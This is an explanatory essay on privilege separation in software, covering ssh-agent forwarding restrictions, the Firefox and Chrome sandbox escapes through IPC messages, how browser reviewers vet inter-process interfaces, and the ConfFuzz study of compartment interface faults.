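Until version 8.9, released in February 2022, the agent could not distinguish a forwarded client from a local one. *SSH agent restriction* (Miller, 2022) describes the change that let it do so. Users can now restrict a key to certain destinations when they load it. For example, a key might work only for logging in to a company's gateway and, through the gateway, to one account on a database server.

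To enforce such a rule, the agent needs a record of the route a request has taken. The SSH client supplies this information in a binding message, which it sends first on each connection to the agent. The message contains an identifier for the SSH session, the server's host key (the public key that identifies the server), the server's signature linking the two, and a flag showing whether the connection is for a login or for forwarding. The agent verifies the signature and keeps the binding until the connection closes. When a user forwards the agent through several machines, each machine's SSH client adds a binding, which gives the agent a list of hops.

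The agent reads the destination from the login message that the client sends for signing. That message already held the user name and session identifier, and version 8.9 added the server's host key. The agent checks these details against the latest binding and the key's restrictions. OpenSSH's server monitor can't make a similar check when it signs a key exchange, because it receives only a hash. A drawback of the agent's check is that a restricted key can't sign anything that lacks a readable destination, such as a software commit.

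Miller considers destinations much more trustworthy than routes. An attacker cannot forge the final destination, because the signature covers the server's host key. But an attacker who controls a machine on a permitted route can use the key for every destination allowed through that machine, and can pass this access to other machines. The attacker can also replay old bindings to make the route look longer. Miller therefore advises users to read a restriction as permission to use a key *through* a host, and to treat it as a delegation "only slightly more trustworthy than the delegate is".

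### When the message does not arrive

The signature in a binding prevents a server from passing itself off as another, but the agent must also handle connections that have no binding. In a 2025 revision of its source code, *ssh-agent.c* (Ylonen, 2025), such a connection counts as "local use" because programs on the user's own machine, such as the tool for loading keys, connect directly and have no SSH session to bind. The agent therefore treats a connection as local until a binding message marks it as remote.

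The developers had anticipated that a binding might fail, so the agent records the attempt before it checks the message. A connection therefore still counts as remote if its binding is malformed or has a bad signature. But before recording the attempt, the agent checked whether the user had locked it. If so, it refused every message except a request to unlock, and did not record the attempted binding.

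OpenSSH (2026) fixed this in version 10.5, in August. According to the release notes, the refused bindings let a remote client perform operations meant only for local use, including adding PKCS#11 tokens and using keys that had destination restrictions. The fault, CVE-2026-73281, undermined both the 2022 restrictions and the 2023 rule about remote modules. It affected users who had locked their agents as a precaution.

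The agent now accepts bindings while locked. *Locking the SSH agent disabled its own restrictions*, a post by the IT services company Everywan, quotes the developers' explanation that forwarding sessions would otherwise be "treated as local, rather than remote". The protocol had not required a locked agent to refuse bindings. A locked agent must suspend sensitive operations, at least signing, but it can safely record where a connection came from.

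The fix removes only one of the ways a binding can go missing. Miller had warned in 2022 that the agent cannot detect forwarding by a tool that does not send bindings. A missing binding may mean that the client is a local program, that the forwarding software is old, or that something has blocked the message. If the agent assumes "local" by default, it gives all of these clients the most extensive rights.

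ssh-agent treats unmarked connections as local, so if the message marking a connection as remote is lost, the remote client gets extra rights while everything appears to work. If unmarked connections counted as remote instead, a local command that did not identify itself would fail, and the user would probably notice. That default would be safer but hard to introduce, because every local program that needs those rights would have to show that it was local, and older programs could not.

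Miller describes an earlier plan that would not have needed the message. The agent would have had several sockets, each offering different keys, and the user would have chosen which socket to forward. A client's rights would have depended on the socket it used, whether or not the agent was locked. Miller rejected the plan because it needed considerable manual configuration and gave no cryptographic guarantee of where someone could use a key. A separate socket for forwarded clients could still complement the bindings, since it would let the agent identify a client as remote even if its binding never arrived.

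*JLSEC-2026-1327*, a security advisory for users of the Julia programming language, rates the 2026 fault as low severity, at 3.5 out of 10. The fault mattered only to people who forwarded their agent to a machine where an attacker could reach the socket, and who relied on the lock or on restrictions for protection. Everywan accepts the score but points out that it does not measure the loss of a control that users thought they had. The company also writes that destination restrictions had caused no visible problem since 2022. This overlooks a logic error involving constrained PKCS#11 keys in the agent, which OpenSSH had already fixed in version 9.6.

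Flaws with low scores often wait a long time for a patch. In 2026, the OpenSSH developers decided to release fixes more often after receiving many reports of bugs found with AI tools. Some of these bugs were later found independently by other researchers, and the developers inferred that attackers could probably find such bugs too.

### Confirming each use, or not forwarding

A user can load a key so that the agent asks for approval before each signature. An attacker on a remote server then can't use the key silently, but can still time a request to coincide with one the user expects. Miller called confirmation "somewhat easy to phish" for this reason, and noted in 2022 that the prompt could not show the destination. Hardware keys that require a touch have a similar weakness. In the 2025 source code, the prompt for a restricted key gives the account name but describes the server only as a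 "listed host".

Confirmation also takes up the user's attention, and people who approve prompts all day are unlikely to examine each one. Bitwarden, a password manager, includes an SSH agent that can remember an approval. In *SSH Agent 'remember until vault is locked' does not work*, a customer complained that requests from forwarded sessions still needed approval every time, which made work on remote machines "tedious".

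Users can also set keys to expire, or remove them when they leave their desks, which Everywan recommends over locking. They then have to reload the keys. The protocol standard advises agents to honour a request to remove all keys regardless of any limits on the client, so that users can act quickly in an emergency. An attacker who sent the same request would only lose access to the keys and inconvenience their owner.

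If the user does not forward the agent, an attacker on a remote server cannot reach it. Miller recommends OpenSSH's ProxyJump option for people who only need to pass through one server to reach another. The user's own machine authenticates to the final destination, and the server in between relays the connection without access to the agent. ProxyJump does not help when a program on the intermediate server has to authenticate, for example to fetch private code. The user must then forward the agent or find another credential for the server, and an attacker could copy a private key stored there. GitHub's *Using SSH agent forwarding* shows how to enable forwarding for one named host and warns against enabling it for all hosts. A destination restriction can limit the exposure further if the service at the other end supports the newer login message.

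Even without forwarding, the agent answers local programs. When a user asked in 2023 whether turning off forwarding was enough to prevent CVE-2023-38408, Miller replied that someone who got past the file permissions could still attack locally, though this was "highly unlikely". The user may not fully trust every local program. OpenSSH 10.1, released in October 2025, moved the agent's sockets out of /tmp, a directory for temporary files. Some programs with restricted file access can still open /tmp, and the developers did not want them to be able to use the agent's keys "ambiently".

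## Firefox and Chrome: messages and handles a page's process should not have been able to send

A web browser's trusted process has to accept many more kinds of request than OpenSSH's monitor does. A login server needs only a few privileged operations, but a web page may need to store data, download a file, open a dialog or make a game controller vibrate. The page's process cannot do any of these itself because it runs untrusted code and is tightly confined, so each feature adds at least one message that the trusted process must accept.

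### One process for the browser, others for its pages

Chrome, which Google builds from the open-source Chromium project, displays web pages in renderer processes. These run inside a sandbox, here a set of operating system restrictions that limits their access to the rest of the computer. A separate browser process runs outside the sandbox and takes the monitor's role, managing the windows and supervising the other processes. Mozilla's Firefox has a similar division between a parent process and the child processes that run pages. An attacker who exploits a bug in the code that displays pages gains control of one page process, and then needs a second flaw to get out of the sandbox, a step called a sandbox escape.

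Chromium's *IPC Reviews* compares the browser process to an operating system's kernel and IPC messages to system calls. Like a kernel, the browser process serves many clients that should not have access to one another's data. An OpenSSH monitor handles only one login, but Chrome's browser process guards data from every site the user visits, and each page process may access some of it. The browser process must therefore determine both whether page processes may make a given kind of request and which site the request is for.

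Chrome's processes communicate through Mojo. Developers list each interface's methods and their argument types in a definition file, and Mojo generates the code that packs, sends and unpacks the messages. That code can reject a malformed message, but it cannot check whether the sender should be allowed to make the request.

### Asking for another site's cookies

Chromium's reviewers use a short example interface to explain what can go wrong. It gives access to cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store in a browser, often to recognise a logged-in user. Its only method, GetCookies(url), takes a web address and returns its cookies.

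As long as a page process runs the code its developers wrote, it requests cookies only for pages it is displaying. But an attacker who controls the process displaying the user's email can send the bank's address to the browser process, which will return cookies that may let the attacker pose as the user at the bank.

The request is well formed, and returning cookies is the method's purpose. The browser process becomes a confused deputy because it can read every site's cookies and relies on the page process to specify which ones to return. The address is also forgeable state, because the page process supplies it to identify the requesting site.

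One way to repair the interface is to remove the address from the request. In *Mojo/IPC Security Review Reference* (2022), dcheng, ajgo and colleagues, cited here by their Chromium account names, illustrate this with local storage, which lets a page keep data in the browser between visits. They warn against having the page process send its origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port by which browsers tell sites apart, along with the data to store. They prefer that the page process send only the data, while the browser process sets up a separate connection for each document and keeps its own record of the document's origin. If GetCookies worked this way, it would take no address, and an attacker in the email page's process would get only the email site's cookies.

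Damien Miller rejected a similar design for ssh-agent partly because users would have had to configure its sockets by hand. A browser avoids this problem because it creates the page processes and their connections itself. Chromium's *Mojo “Style” Guide* says that a method that needs a page process to send it an origin has "a conceptual error, and quite possibly, a vulnerability".

Some requests still have to name a site or a file, and the browser process must check that name against its own records before acting on it. Chromium has shared functions for this, including one that determines whether a given process may use a given origin's data. If GetCookies still took an address, the browser process would call this function first, and if the check failed, it would ignore the request and terminate the page process. When Chrome's network service, a separate process that fetches data, cannot confirm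 which site started a request, it instead treats the request as coming from a special origin that matches no site.

Both repairs depend on the browser process having the right record when a message arrives. The developers mention timing problems with the function that returns a page's current origin, which can matter when a page is moving from one site to another. The repairs also cannot separate two sites that share a page process. An attacker who controls the process controls the connections of every document in it, so the browser must run the sites in different processes to protect them from each other.

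### A dialog that could load any page

Firefox had a fault of this kind in a message called Prompt:Open. When a web page needs a dialog, such as a confirmation prompt, its child process sends this message and the parent process opens the window. Firefox builds its dialogs as internal pages, and the message contained the address of the page to open. The child's code always sent one of two addresses, but the parent opened any address it received.

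Mozilla's *Security vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 67.0.4 and Firefox ESR 60.7.2* (2019) attributes CVE-2019-11708 to insufficient vetting of a message's parameters. A compromised child process could choose web content and have the parent process open it outside the sandbox.

Letting a child process make the parent open a page was dangerous because the parent contained the same JavaScript engine as the child processes, with the same bugs. An attacker who had exploited one of those bugs to take over a child could have the parent load the same hostile page and exploit the bug again there.

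Attackers did this to employees of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in June 2019. According to Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos, the campaign seems to have begun on 30 May, when around a dozen employees received an email from someone claiming to be a research grants administrator at the University of Cambridge. The email came from the university's real domain, contained nothing malicious and referred to the recipients' backgrounds. *Firefox breakout observed in the wild*, Mozilla's record of the bug, includes Coinbase's report that its monitoring tools had shown a malicious page causing Firefox to run a command that downloaded and started malware.

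Mozilla's engineers found two flaws in the captured code. The first, CVE-2019-11707, was an error in the JavaScript engine, and the second, in Prompt:Open, allowed an escape from the sandbox. Tenable's *CVE-2019-11707, CVE-2019-11708* credits Coinbase and Samuel Groß of Google's Project Zero with reporting the flaws. The developers had already fixed the JavaScript error in their development code, but users did not yet have the fix. Coinbase had seen the exploit work only on Macs, but Mozilla's engineers thought both flaws affected every operating system and every version back to at least Firefox 60.

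Fixing the JavaScript error alone would have stopped this attack, but attackers could have used Prompt:Open again with the next such error. Mozilla released a fix for the message on 20 June 2019. On the same day, Hofmann (2019), in *Bug 1560192*, moved the choice of page into the parent. The title describes the change only as a clean-up, but the date and content match the advisory. The child now sends the type of dialog it needs, and the parent opens the dialog with a list if the type is "select" and the common dialog otherwise.

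The parent only ever needed to open two pages, but it accepted the address of any page. The developers removed this argument, which an attacker could change, so they did not have to write a rule for which addresses were safe. OpenSSH's developers had handled the repeated user name in the same way.

In Mozilla's source code from September 2025, the parent still chooses between the two pages. The parent also uses its own records to identify the page that sent the request, and ignores the request unless that page is active in its tab.

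A broader defence would prevent the parent from loading web pages, regardless of which message triggered the load. In Mozilla's *Disallow web documents loaded from the parent process*, an engineer drafted a patch to do this and found that it broke automated tests that load pages from a server on the same machine. The developers would have to exempt or change those tests. The rule would have blocked the attack on Coinbase at its second step, and would limit the damage from any other message with the same mistake.

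### A handle that meant something else to the receiver

In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky detected attacks on media outlets, universities, government bodies and other organisations in Russia. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* describes how the attackers sent personal invitations to an academic forum, with links that infected anyone who opened them in Chrome or another Chromium-based browser. Kaspersky did not obtain the exploit that took over the page process, but it recovered the one that escaped the sandbox, which used the vulnerability CVE-2025-2783.

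The fault involved handles, which Windows programs use to refer to things such as open files, processes and threads (a thread is a sequence of instructions running within a process). Like a Unix file descriptor, a handle is a number that has meaning only within one process. To share access, a program calls DuplicateHandle, which takes a handle from one process and creates a corresponding handle in another. Sandboxed page processes don't have the rights to do this between themselves, so Chrome's browser process does it for them.

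Windows also has pseudo handles, fixed values whose meaning depends on the program using them. The value -1 means the current process and -2 means the current thread, so a program can refer to itself without opening a real handle.

A compromised page process could send -2, which in Windows means "the current thread", in place of an ordinary handle. When the browser process asked Windows to copy the handle, the current thread was the browser process's own. The browser process therefore created a real handle to its own thread and passed it to the page process. The attacker could then use that handle to take control of the thread and run code outside the sandbox.

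This made the browser process a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used its own authority on a name the page process had chosen. An ordinary handle works like a capability, so a page process can pass on only the access it already has. The value -2 looked like a handle but carried no access, and what it referred to depended on which process used it.

Chrome's developers had already guarded against -1, which Windows also returns when a program fails to open a file. Chromium's *Security guidelines for HANDLEs on Windows* describes the accident this can cause. If the browser process fails to open a file for a page process, does not notice, and copies the result to the page process, it gives the page process a handle to the browser process. According to Kaspersky, the code for messages between processes checked for -1 but not for -2 or other pseudo handles.

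*Avoid receiving or sending sentinel handle values* (Gough, 2025) fixed this on 24 March by making Chrome reject every handle value from -1 to -12, both when sending and when receiving. No documentation listed these values, but fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of unusual inputs, had found problems with DuplicateHandle down to -12, so that became the lower limit. A real handle is very unlikely to fall in that range, so the check should not break legitimate messages.

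MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025), the official vulnerability record, lists Chrome 134.0.6998.177 as the first fixed version and describes the flaw only as an "incorrect handle provided in unspecified circumstances". Mozilla's engineers knew little more when they began to examine Firefox. Andrew McCreight opened Mozilla's *Investigate Windows Chromium pseudo handle issue* on the day Chromium published its patch. Firefox also used Mojo, but an older version without the component that Chromium had changed, so the engineers could not copy the patch. They found similar code in the part of Firefox that accepts handles from other processes and fixed it before they were sure how the attack on Chrome worked. One engineer thought an attacker could exploit the fault in Firefox, and Mozilla rated it critical.

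The Firefox fault is CVE-2025-2857. Mozilla's developers fixed it using a check they borrowed from Chromium, as they note in a code comment. They released the fix for the current version of Firefox and two long-term support versions.

McCreight listed other places where Firefox copied a handle from another process into the current one, including code for shared memory, the Windows registry, crash reports and printing. A colleague explained that such a copy would be dangerous if the parent then used the handle unsafely or passed it back to the child. One of the calls was safe because Windows would reject a thread handle where it expected another type of object.

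### A fix in Windows or a warning to developers

The Mozilla engineer who wrote the repair later tested DuplicateHandle directly with a small program. The results changed the engineer's mind about whether Microsoft was responsible, and Mozilla sent Microsoft's security team a report that included the program.

According to the report, when a program uses the function to copy the value -1 from another process, it gets a handle to that process. This is documented behaviour, and it gives the source process no new access, because a process already has access to itself. If the program copies -2, however, it gets a handle to its own current thread, which the source process never had access to.

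Browser developers had assumed that a page process must already have access to any object whose handle it named, so sending back a copy would be harmless. This was true for ordinary handles and for -1, but not for -2. Mozilla wanted DuplicateHandle to fail for every pseudo handle except -1 when the source was another process. This would protect every program that used the function, even if its developers didn't know about the problem.

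Microsoft replied that it planned to clarify the behaviour in its documentation, which Mozilla's engineer took to mean that the function itself would not change. The record does not include Microsoft's reasons. Changing such a widely used function could break programs that depend on its current behaviour, but a documentation change leaves each developer to find the warning and add a check. Kaspersky expects similar faults in other applications and in Windows's own services, which favours Mozilla's proposal. Even if Microsoft changed the function, browsers would need their own checks until every supported version of Windows had the fix.

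In 2024, Microsoft's *DuplicateHandle function (handleapi.h)* described the source handle as an open handle "valid in the context of the source process". By June 2026, Microsoft had added to that description.

### What reviewers look for

Chromium's developers ask for a security review of every change, however simple, to the messages between processes. The reviewer first works out which processes the message connects, which way the data flows and which end might be hostile. The reviewer then considers what new power the message gives that end, such as reading an unrelated page's cookies or writing to any file, and what would break if the sender supplied malicious input.

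An interface can make some malicious input impossible to express. The developers give the example of a point in space. If the point arrives as a list of numbers, the receiver has to check that there are exactly three. If the message has separate fields for x, y and z, even a hostile sender cannot supply more or fewer than three numbers.

Dcheng and colleagues apply the same idea to the order and scope of requests. Their examples replace rules that the receiver must enforce with interfaces that give the sender fewer ways to break them.

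| Interface to avoid | What a hostile sender could do | Preferred interface |
|---|---|---|
| A video decoder that the sender must initialise before use | Skip the first step or repeat it | A request that takes the settings and returns a decoder |
| Separate requests to raise and lower a count of active users | Push the count below zero | A connection that counts as one user until it closes |
| A network service that also lets callers monitor and change requests | Interfere with other network traffic | A separate interface for the monitoring functions, open only to trusted callers |

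dcheng and colleagues also tell reviewers to ask what happens if a hostile process repeats messages, sends them out of order or invents an identifier. If a feature is still switched off, the browser process should confirm this before accepting its messages. OpenSSH's monitor lacked such a check when it accepted PAM requests for login methods that the administrator had disabled. Redundant arguments are another warning sign, because different parts of the code may rely on different copies. In the guide's example, a message contains a piece of data and a separate statement of its length, and the two may not match.

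The reviewers want to see how the browser will use a new message before they approve it. They report that at least one sandbox escape got through review because nobody could tell that page processes would have access to a new interface. For similar reasons, Chromium's developers discourage adding methods to an interface before writing the code that implements them.

Chromium's style guide uses the term "privilege-presuming data" for claims, such as an origin or a file path, that a process should be able to make only if it has the corresponding rights. The guide advises developers to avoid sending such data if possible and otherwise to verify it. It gives downloads as an example. If the browser process saved a file wherever the page process asked, an attacker could overwrite a file of commands that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The page process should therefore send only a file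 name. If the name includes a directory, the browser process should terminate the sender, because an uncompromised page process would never send such a name. Otherwise, the browser process should clean up the name, for example by removing leading dots, and save the file in a directory it chooses itself.

Chromium treats a message that a page's process should never be able to send as evidence of an attack. The browser process reports the message as bad, which ends the page process that sent it, rather than correcting the message or carrying on without it. OpenSSH's monitor shuts itself down in this situation, which ends only one connection. If the browser process did the same, the user would lose every page. Developers have to be certain that correct code can never send the message, or an ordinary bug will close pages for users who are not under attack.

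Mozilla's *Document security 'policy' on privileged chrome api access in the child* gives similar guidelines, which developers collected while dividing desktop Firefox into processes. The parent must never let a page identify itself, and it must enforce permissions even if the child has already checked them for speed or simplicity. The developers also recommended narrow requests. For example, a child that needs to change one browser setting should have a request that can change only that setting.

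A developer can know these rules and still forget a check. Mozilla's *Security/Tainting IPC Data* describes a way to have the programming language catch a missing check. A developer can mark a message as "tainted" so that its arguments arrive in a wrapper. Other code can pass the wrapper around but cannot compare the value inside or calculate with it. To take the value out, the developer has to write a condition it must meet. If the value fails, the program either stops or uses a default, depending on which form the developer chose.

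The wrapper also shows reviewers where each check happens. But developers must choose to use it for each message, and they can remove it without checking the data if they write a justification. It also does not ensure that a check is strict enough. For example, a developer could have wrapped the address in Prompt:Open and then accepted any valid web address.

### What review could have caught

In the Prompt:Open fault, the child sent an address and the parent opened it with greater privileges. A reviewer would have found the fault by asking the usual question of what would happen if the child sent a different address. The mistake was visible in the code on both sides of the message, and seeing it required no special knowledge of the operating system. Mozilla was already advising developers to use narrow requests and send fewer parameters before the fault was discovered.

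The handle fault was harder to find by reading. Chromium's reviewers do ask whether a sender can forge an identifier, and a handle is an identifier. But a reviewer who read in Microsoft's description that the source handle had to be valid in the source process could reasonably have inferred that copying the handle could not give that process anything new. Chromium (2025) still has a code comment that there appears to be no official documentation of the specific pseudo-handle values.

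The rules also directed attention away from the lower-level code that moves handles between processes, where the fault was. Dcheng and colleagues advise developers to send wrapped objects, such as a read-only file, instead of raw handles. This is good advice for designing an interface, but the wrapped objects still contain handles, which the same code moves. Chromium's tools automatically require an IPC security reviewer only for files that define messages or translate their data. The guide also calls for reviews of other relevant changes, but the tools do not enforce this.

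Some people had known of the danger for years. Chromium's 2019 code already had a function to recognise pseudo handles, with a comment about the values that fuzzing had found. The function was in an older part of Mojo, and the newer part that attackers exploited in 2025 did not use it. Gough's patch moved it into shared code so that both parts could call it. In September 2023, a reader commenting on a developer blog post by Microsoft (2023) also warned against accidentally copying the -2 value to another process.

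Documentation from Microsoft would have helped. So would a rule that developers who replace a component must carry over its security checks or explain why they are unnecessary. A reviewer could apply that rule by comparing the old code with the new, without understanding Windows. The rule would not have uncovered the behaviour in the first place. Fuzzing uncovered it for Chromium, and Mozilla's engineer needed a test program to establish exactly what the function did.

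After the attack, Chromium's developers wrote rules for using Windows handles, which reviewers can check other code against. Code should normally keep a handle in a wrapper that refuses pseudo handles, and represent a missing handle with a null value, which cannot be mistaken for the current process. Code that receives a handle from another process should also check that it refers to the expected type of object.

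On 22 April 2025, about four weeks after Gough's repair, an outside researcher reported another sandbox escape, CVE-2025-4609. Cimpanu (2025), in *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug*, places it in ipcz, the same Mojo library as the handle fault. Google fixed it in mid-May and paid the highest reward in its bug bounty programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*. Gough, in *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*, describes both as logic bugs, the kind he expects to remain once developers have eliminated memory-handling errors.

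## Testing the boundaries of existing programs: the ConfFuzz study

OpenSSH's developers designed their monitor's requests by hand and assumed the sender would be hostile. Few projects have the time or expertise to do this for a large existing program, so researchers have looked for ways to divide such programs with few code changes. The easiest place to divide a program is usually where one part already calls functions in another, as when it calls a library to decode images. Those function calls become the request interface.

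A function written for trusted callers may use a memory address without checking it, rely on the caller to call another function first, or return a structure containing internal data. In an undivided program this adds little danger, because an attacker who controls the caller can already reach the function's memory. Once a boundary separates the function from its caller, any of these behaviors may let the attacker cross that boundary.

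Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) describe this problem from experience in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*. They isolated third-party media libraries inside Firefox's page processes, where the surrounding code trusted those libraries completely. They report making numerous mistakes as they changed that code and discovering many of the bugs only after they built a tool, RLBox, to help find them.

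### Requests generated from function calls

In 2004, Brumley and Song presented *Privtrans*, a tool that divides C programs almost automatically. The programmer marks a few variables or functions as privileged, such as the variable that holds a private key. Privtrans traces where the marked data can go and replaces each function call that may use it with a request to a monitor. The monitor unpacks the arguments, checks them against any policy the programmer has written, runs the original function and returns the result.

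Some results are privileged, such as a network socket that only the superuser may open. The monitor keeps these in a table and gives the unprivileged process a random number that identifies the entry. The process sends this number in later requests, and it cannot guess the number of an entry it was never given. OpenSSH's monitor passes open file descriptors to the unprivileged process, but Brumley and Song avoided this because the monitor could then no longer control how that process used them.

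Privtrans required little work from programmers. Two annotations were enough for OpenSSH, where it changed 42 calls and produced a division similar to the one Provos and colleagues had made by hand. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, finding the right places for two annotations took about 20 minutes. Dividing the programs slowed a small web server by 6% and ping, which tests whether another machine responds, by 46%.

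The requests that Privtrans generates closely follow the program's original calls. In ping, it changed 31 calls, 21 of which set socket options. A developer designing the interface by hand might have offered a single request to send a test message of limited size. With Privtrans, the programmer has to write such a limit into the monitor as a policy.

Brumley and Song describe how to derive one kind of policy automatically, by working out the order in which the original program can make its privileged calls and refusing any other order. If the program makes a call in a loop, however, this policy allows that call any number of times. It also does not check the call's arguments. In the divided OpenSSL, the monitor keeps the private key, but without a further rule it will decrypt whatever the unprivileged process sends.

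### Altering data at the boundary

Later tools made it easier to divide programs, but most of them left the new interfaces unprotected. In *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (2022), Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues built ConfFuzz, a fuzzer that detects crashes, to measure the consequences. ConfFuzz works inside the running program and alters the data that passes between two of its components, to simulate an attacker who has taken over one of them. Most fuzzers instead supply malformed data from outside the program, for example in a damaged image file.

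ConfFuzz uses the compiled program's debugging information to find the functions that cross the boundary and the types of their arguments. It inserts its own code at each crossing, then runs the program on an ordinary task, such as converting an image. As calls cross the boundary, it might replace an address with an invalid one, set a length to the largest possible value, or overwrite part of a shared structure. A separate tool, AddressSanitizer, detects illegal uses of memory.

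ConfFuzz ignores crashes in the component it treats as hostile, since an attacker gains nothing by crashing code they already control. It groups duplicate crashes, replays each new one, and removes alterations one at a time to find the smallest set that still causes the crash. Once new crashes become rare, it alters early calls less often so the program can run further and reveal later faults.

The study covers two trust arrangements, sandboxes and safeboxes. An untrusted library in a sandbox can attack the application through the values it returns, shared memory, and the arguments it passes when it calls the application's functions. A hostile application can attack a component in a safebox, such as an encryption library, through the arguments of its calls, shared memory, and the values it returns when the component calls back. The safebox arrangement more closely resembles a monitor receiving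 requests.

Lefeuvre and colleagues tested 25 applications, including the Apache and Nginx web servers, the FFmpeg video converter and the sudo command, which runs programs as another user. They combined these with 36 interfaces to make 31 sandbox scenarios and 8 safebox scenarios. Earlier researchers had proposed 16 of these 39 scenarios as uses for their own compartmentalization frameworks. Only 2 of the 12 frameworks protected against any of the interface faults in the study.

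### 629 potential vulnerabilities

Lefeuvre and colleagues recorded 15,371 crashes, which they traced to 629 distinct faults. Only three scenarios produced none. The table gives the faults by effect. About a third have more than one effect, so the rows add up to more than 629.

| Effect on the victim | Untrusted library (379 faults) | Protected component (250 faults) | Total | Attacker can vary the address |
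|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Illegal read | 246 | 154 | 400 | 289 |
| Illegal write | 124 | 60 | 184 | 122 |
| Illegal execution | 12 | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| Misuse of the memory allocator | 24 | 78 | 102 | not tested |
| Use of a null pointer | 195 | 103 | 298 | not tested |

The last column separates faults that may only crash the victim from those that would probably let an attacker choose which memory the victim accesses. To tell them apart, ConfFuzz adjusted the altered value slightly and checked whether the address that the victim tried to use changed with it. Every safebox scenario had at least one read of the second kind, which is serious because a safebox is usually meant to keep a secret.

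ConfFuzz tests ordinary programs at places where a developer might divide them, so most of the 629 potential vulnerabilities it found would matter only if someone made that division and left the interface unchanged. One fault in sudo was already dangerous. The program read and wrote past the end of passwords shorter than eight characters, and an ordinary user could trigger this by typing one. The fault, CVE-2022-43995, was about ten years old.

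The totals also depend heavily on what the researchers tested. A single pairing, the encryption program GPG and its library libgcrypt, accounts for 77 of the 102 allocator faults. The researchers ran each application in only one configuration, and the one for Nginx exercised just 11 of the 96 functions in the interface to OpenSSL's libssl library, so the true number of faults at these boundaries is probably higher.

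*CIVSCOPE* (Chien, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2023) also notes that this kind of testing can establish only a minimum. It instead analyses the Linux source code, looking for every path by which a caller's argument could influence the address or size used in a memory operation. It found such paths in 395 of 4,394 driver interfaces and 68 of 648 interfaces to the core kernel. Nearly half the paths had no condition that might stop a bad value. This method overcounts, because it includes some paths that a running program could never take.

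### One function and 71 faults

Lefeuvre and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of functions in an interface and the number of faults. The complexity of the data mattered more, and a handful of structures often accounted for most of an interface's faults.

Apache is a good example because the researchers could isolate the same feature at two different boundaries. Apache uses a module to display text written in Markdown, a simple formatting language, and the module in turn uses a library. ConfFuzz found 71 faults at the module's interface, which has a single function, and about a fifth as many at the library's, which has four. Apache gives every module, but not the library, a structure describing the current web request. The structure has more than 75 fields, many of which point to further structures, including Apache's own connection records, memory pools and locks.

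Provos and colleagues recommended a small number of request types for OpenSSH. That advice works best when each request is also simple, because a developer could reduce an interface to one request and still expose most of the program through that request's arguments.

The three scenarios without faults all had interfaces that sent data in only one direction. The su command, for instance, passes log entries to a logging library and uses nothing the library returns. Lefeuvre and colleagues checked these interfaces by hand and concluded that the library could not attack the application through them. A compromised logging library could presumably still write false logs.

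For interfaces that must pass data in both directions, the ConfFuzz study recommends copying each object before checking it, keeping internal state out of shared structures, and having the trusted side allocate memory. It also recommends checking data as soon as it arrives. In the file-transfer tool curl, one library's corrupted data passed through the application unchecked and crashed a second library, although the two never communicated directly.

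To avoid ambiguity about which component should close a file, the ConfFuzz study suggests that components exchange file paths and open files separately. This is in tension with the lesson of Hardy's compiler. It works if each component has only the rights it should use for that file, but a privileged component would be safer receiving a file descriptor.

### Leaked data, corrupted data and bad timing

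Lefeuvre and colleagues call these faults compartment interface vulnerabilities and divide them into three classes.

Data leaks expose either secrets or the addresses of objects in memory. Narayan and colleagues found an address leak in the code that connects Firefox to libjpeg, a library for decoding images. Firefox stored the address of its decoder object in a structure that libjpeg could read. A compromised library could use that address to work out where Firefox's code was in memory. Operating systems randomise that location to make other attacks harder.

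Data corruption occurs when the victim relies on a bad pointer, size or object from the other compartment. For example, FFmpeg calls its library libavcodec to get text describing how the library was built, and receives a pointer to that text. Hu, Sun and Olivier (2026), in *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair*, point out that FFmpeg uses the pointer without checking it. If libavcodec were isolated and an attacker took it over, the attacker could crash FFmpeg by returning a null pointer, which refers to no usable memory. A check for null would stop that attack, but FFmpeg would also need to reject other invalid addresses and text with no end marker.

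The third class, temporal violations, covers calls in the wrong order, corrupted locks, and data that changes between a check and its use. For example, Firefox and libjpeg shared a record of which row of an image they had reached. Firefox checked that the row number was within the image, then read the number again to decide where to write. A compromised libjpeg running at the same time could change the number between the two reads, making Firefox write outside the image. Firefox can prevent this by making a private copy of the number and using it for both steps.

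Lefeuvre and colleagues found a flaw in how Nginx handles locks. Its developers had already divided the program into worker processes, which handle network traffic, and a more privileged master process, which supervises them. If a worker crashes, the master releases any locks that worker held in shared memory. A compromised worker could corrupt a lock before crashing, making the master write to the wrong place in memory. The effect was small because the master overwrites a location only if it contains the worker's process ID.

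All three classes overlap with faults found in hand-designed interfaces. An interface is too broad when it passes a structure that reveals more than the recipient needs. A victim that follows a hostile pointer is a confused deputy, because it uses its own memory access rights on an address the attacker chose. The row number in Firefox is forgeable state, because the other side can change it after the check.

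### Requests that do not cause a crash

ConfFuzz is best at finding corrupted data, because bad pointers and sizes often cause crashes. It can also detect some corrupted locks and, by skipping calls, some ordering errors. It does not look for leaks or for data that changes between a check and its use. The 629 faults it found all involve corrupted data or corrupted locks.

A more important gap is in detecting well-formed requests that the trusted side should refuse. When a compromised process sent OpenSSH's monitor a second user name, the name was valid text and the monitor handled it without a memory error. Firefox's Prompt:Open message likewise carried a valid web address. A tool that looks for crashes would flag neither request. To recognise the OpenSSH fault, a fuzzer would need a rule from the developers, for example that the server must log in the same user whose password it checked.

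A crash sometimes leads researchers to a harmful request that causes no crash itself. Lefeuvre and colleagues examined an internal OpenSSL encryption function that other researchers had proposed placing in a safebox. The caller supplies the addresses of the data, the key and the output. A fuzzer can detect the problem because altering these addresses can cause a crash. But an attacker could supply valid addresses, so that the function runs normally but treats the secret key as data, and then recover the key from the output.

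Lefeuvre and colleagues say that to prevent this attack, the protected component would have to remember where the valid keys are and refuse any request whose data or output overlaps them. Checking that each address is valid would not prevent it. They conclude that a robust safebox for these keys requires redesigning the interface.

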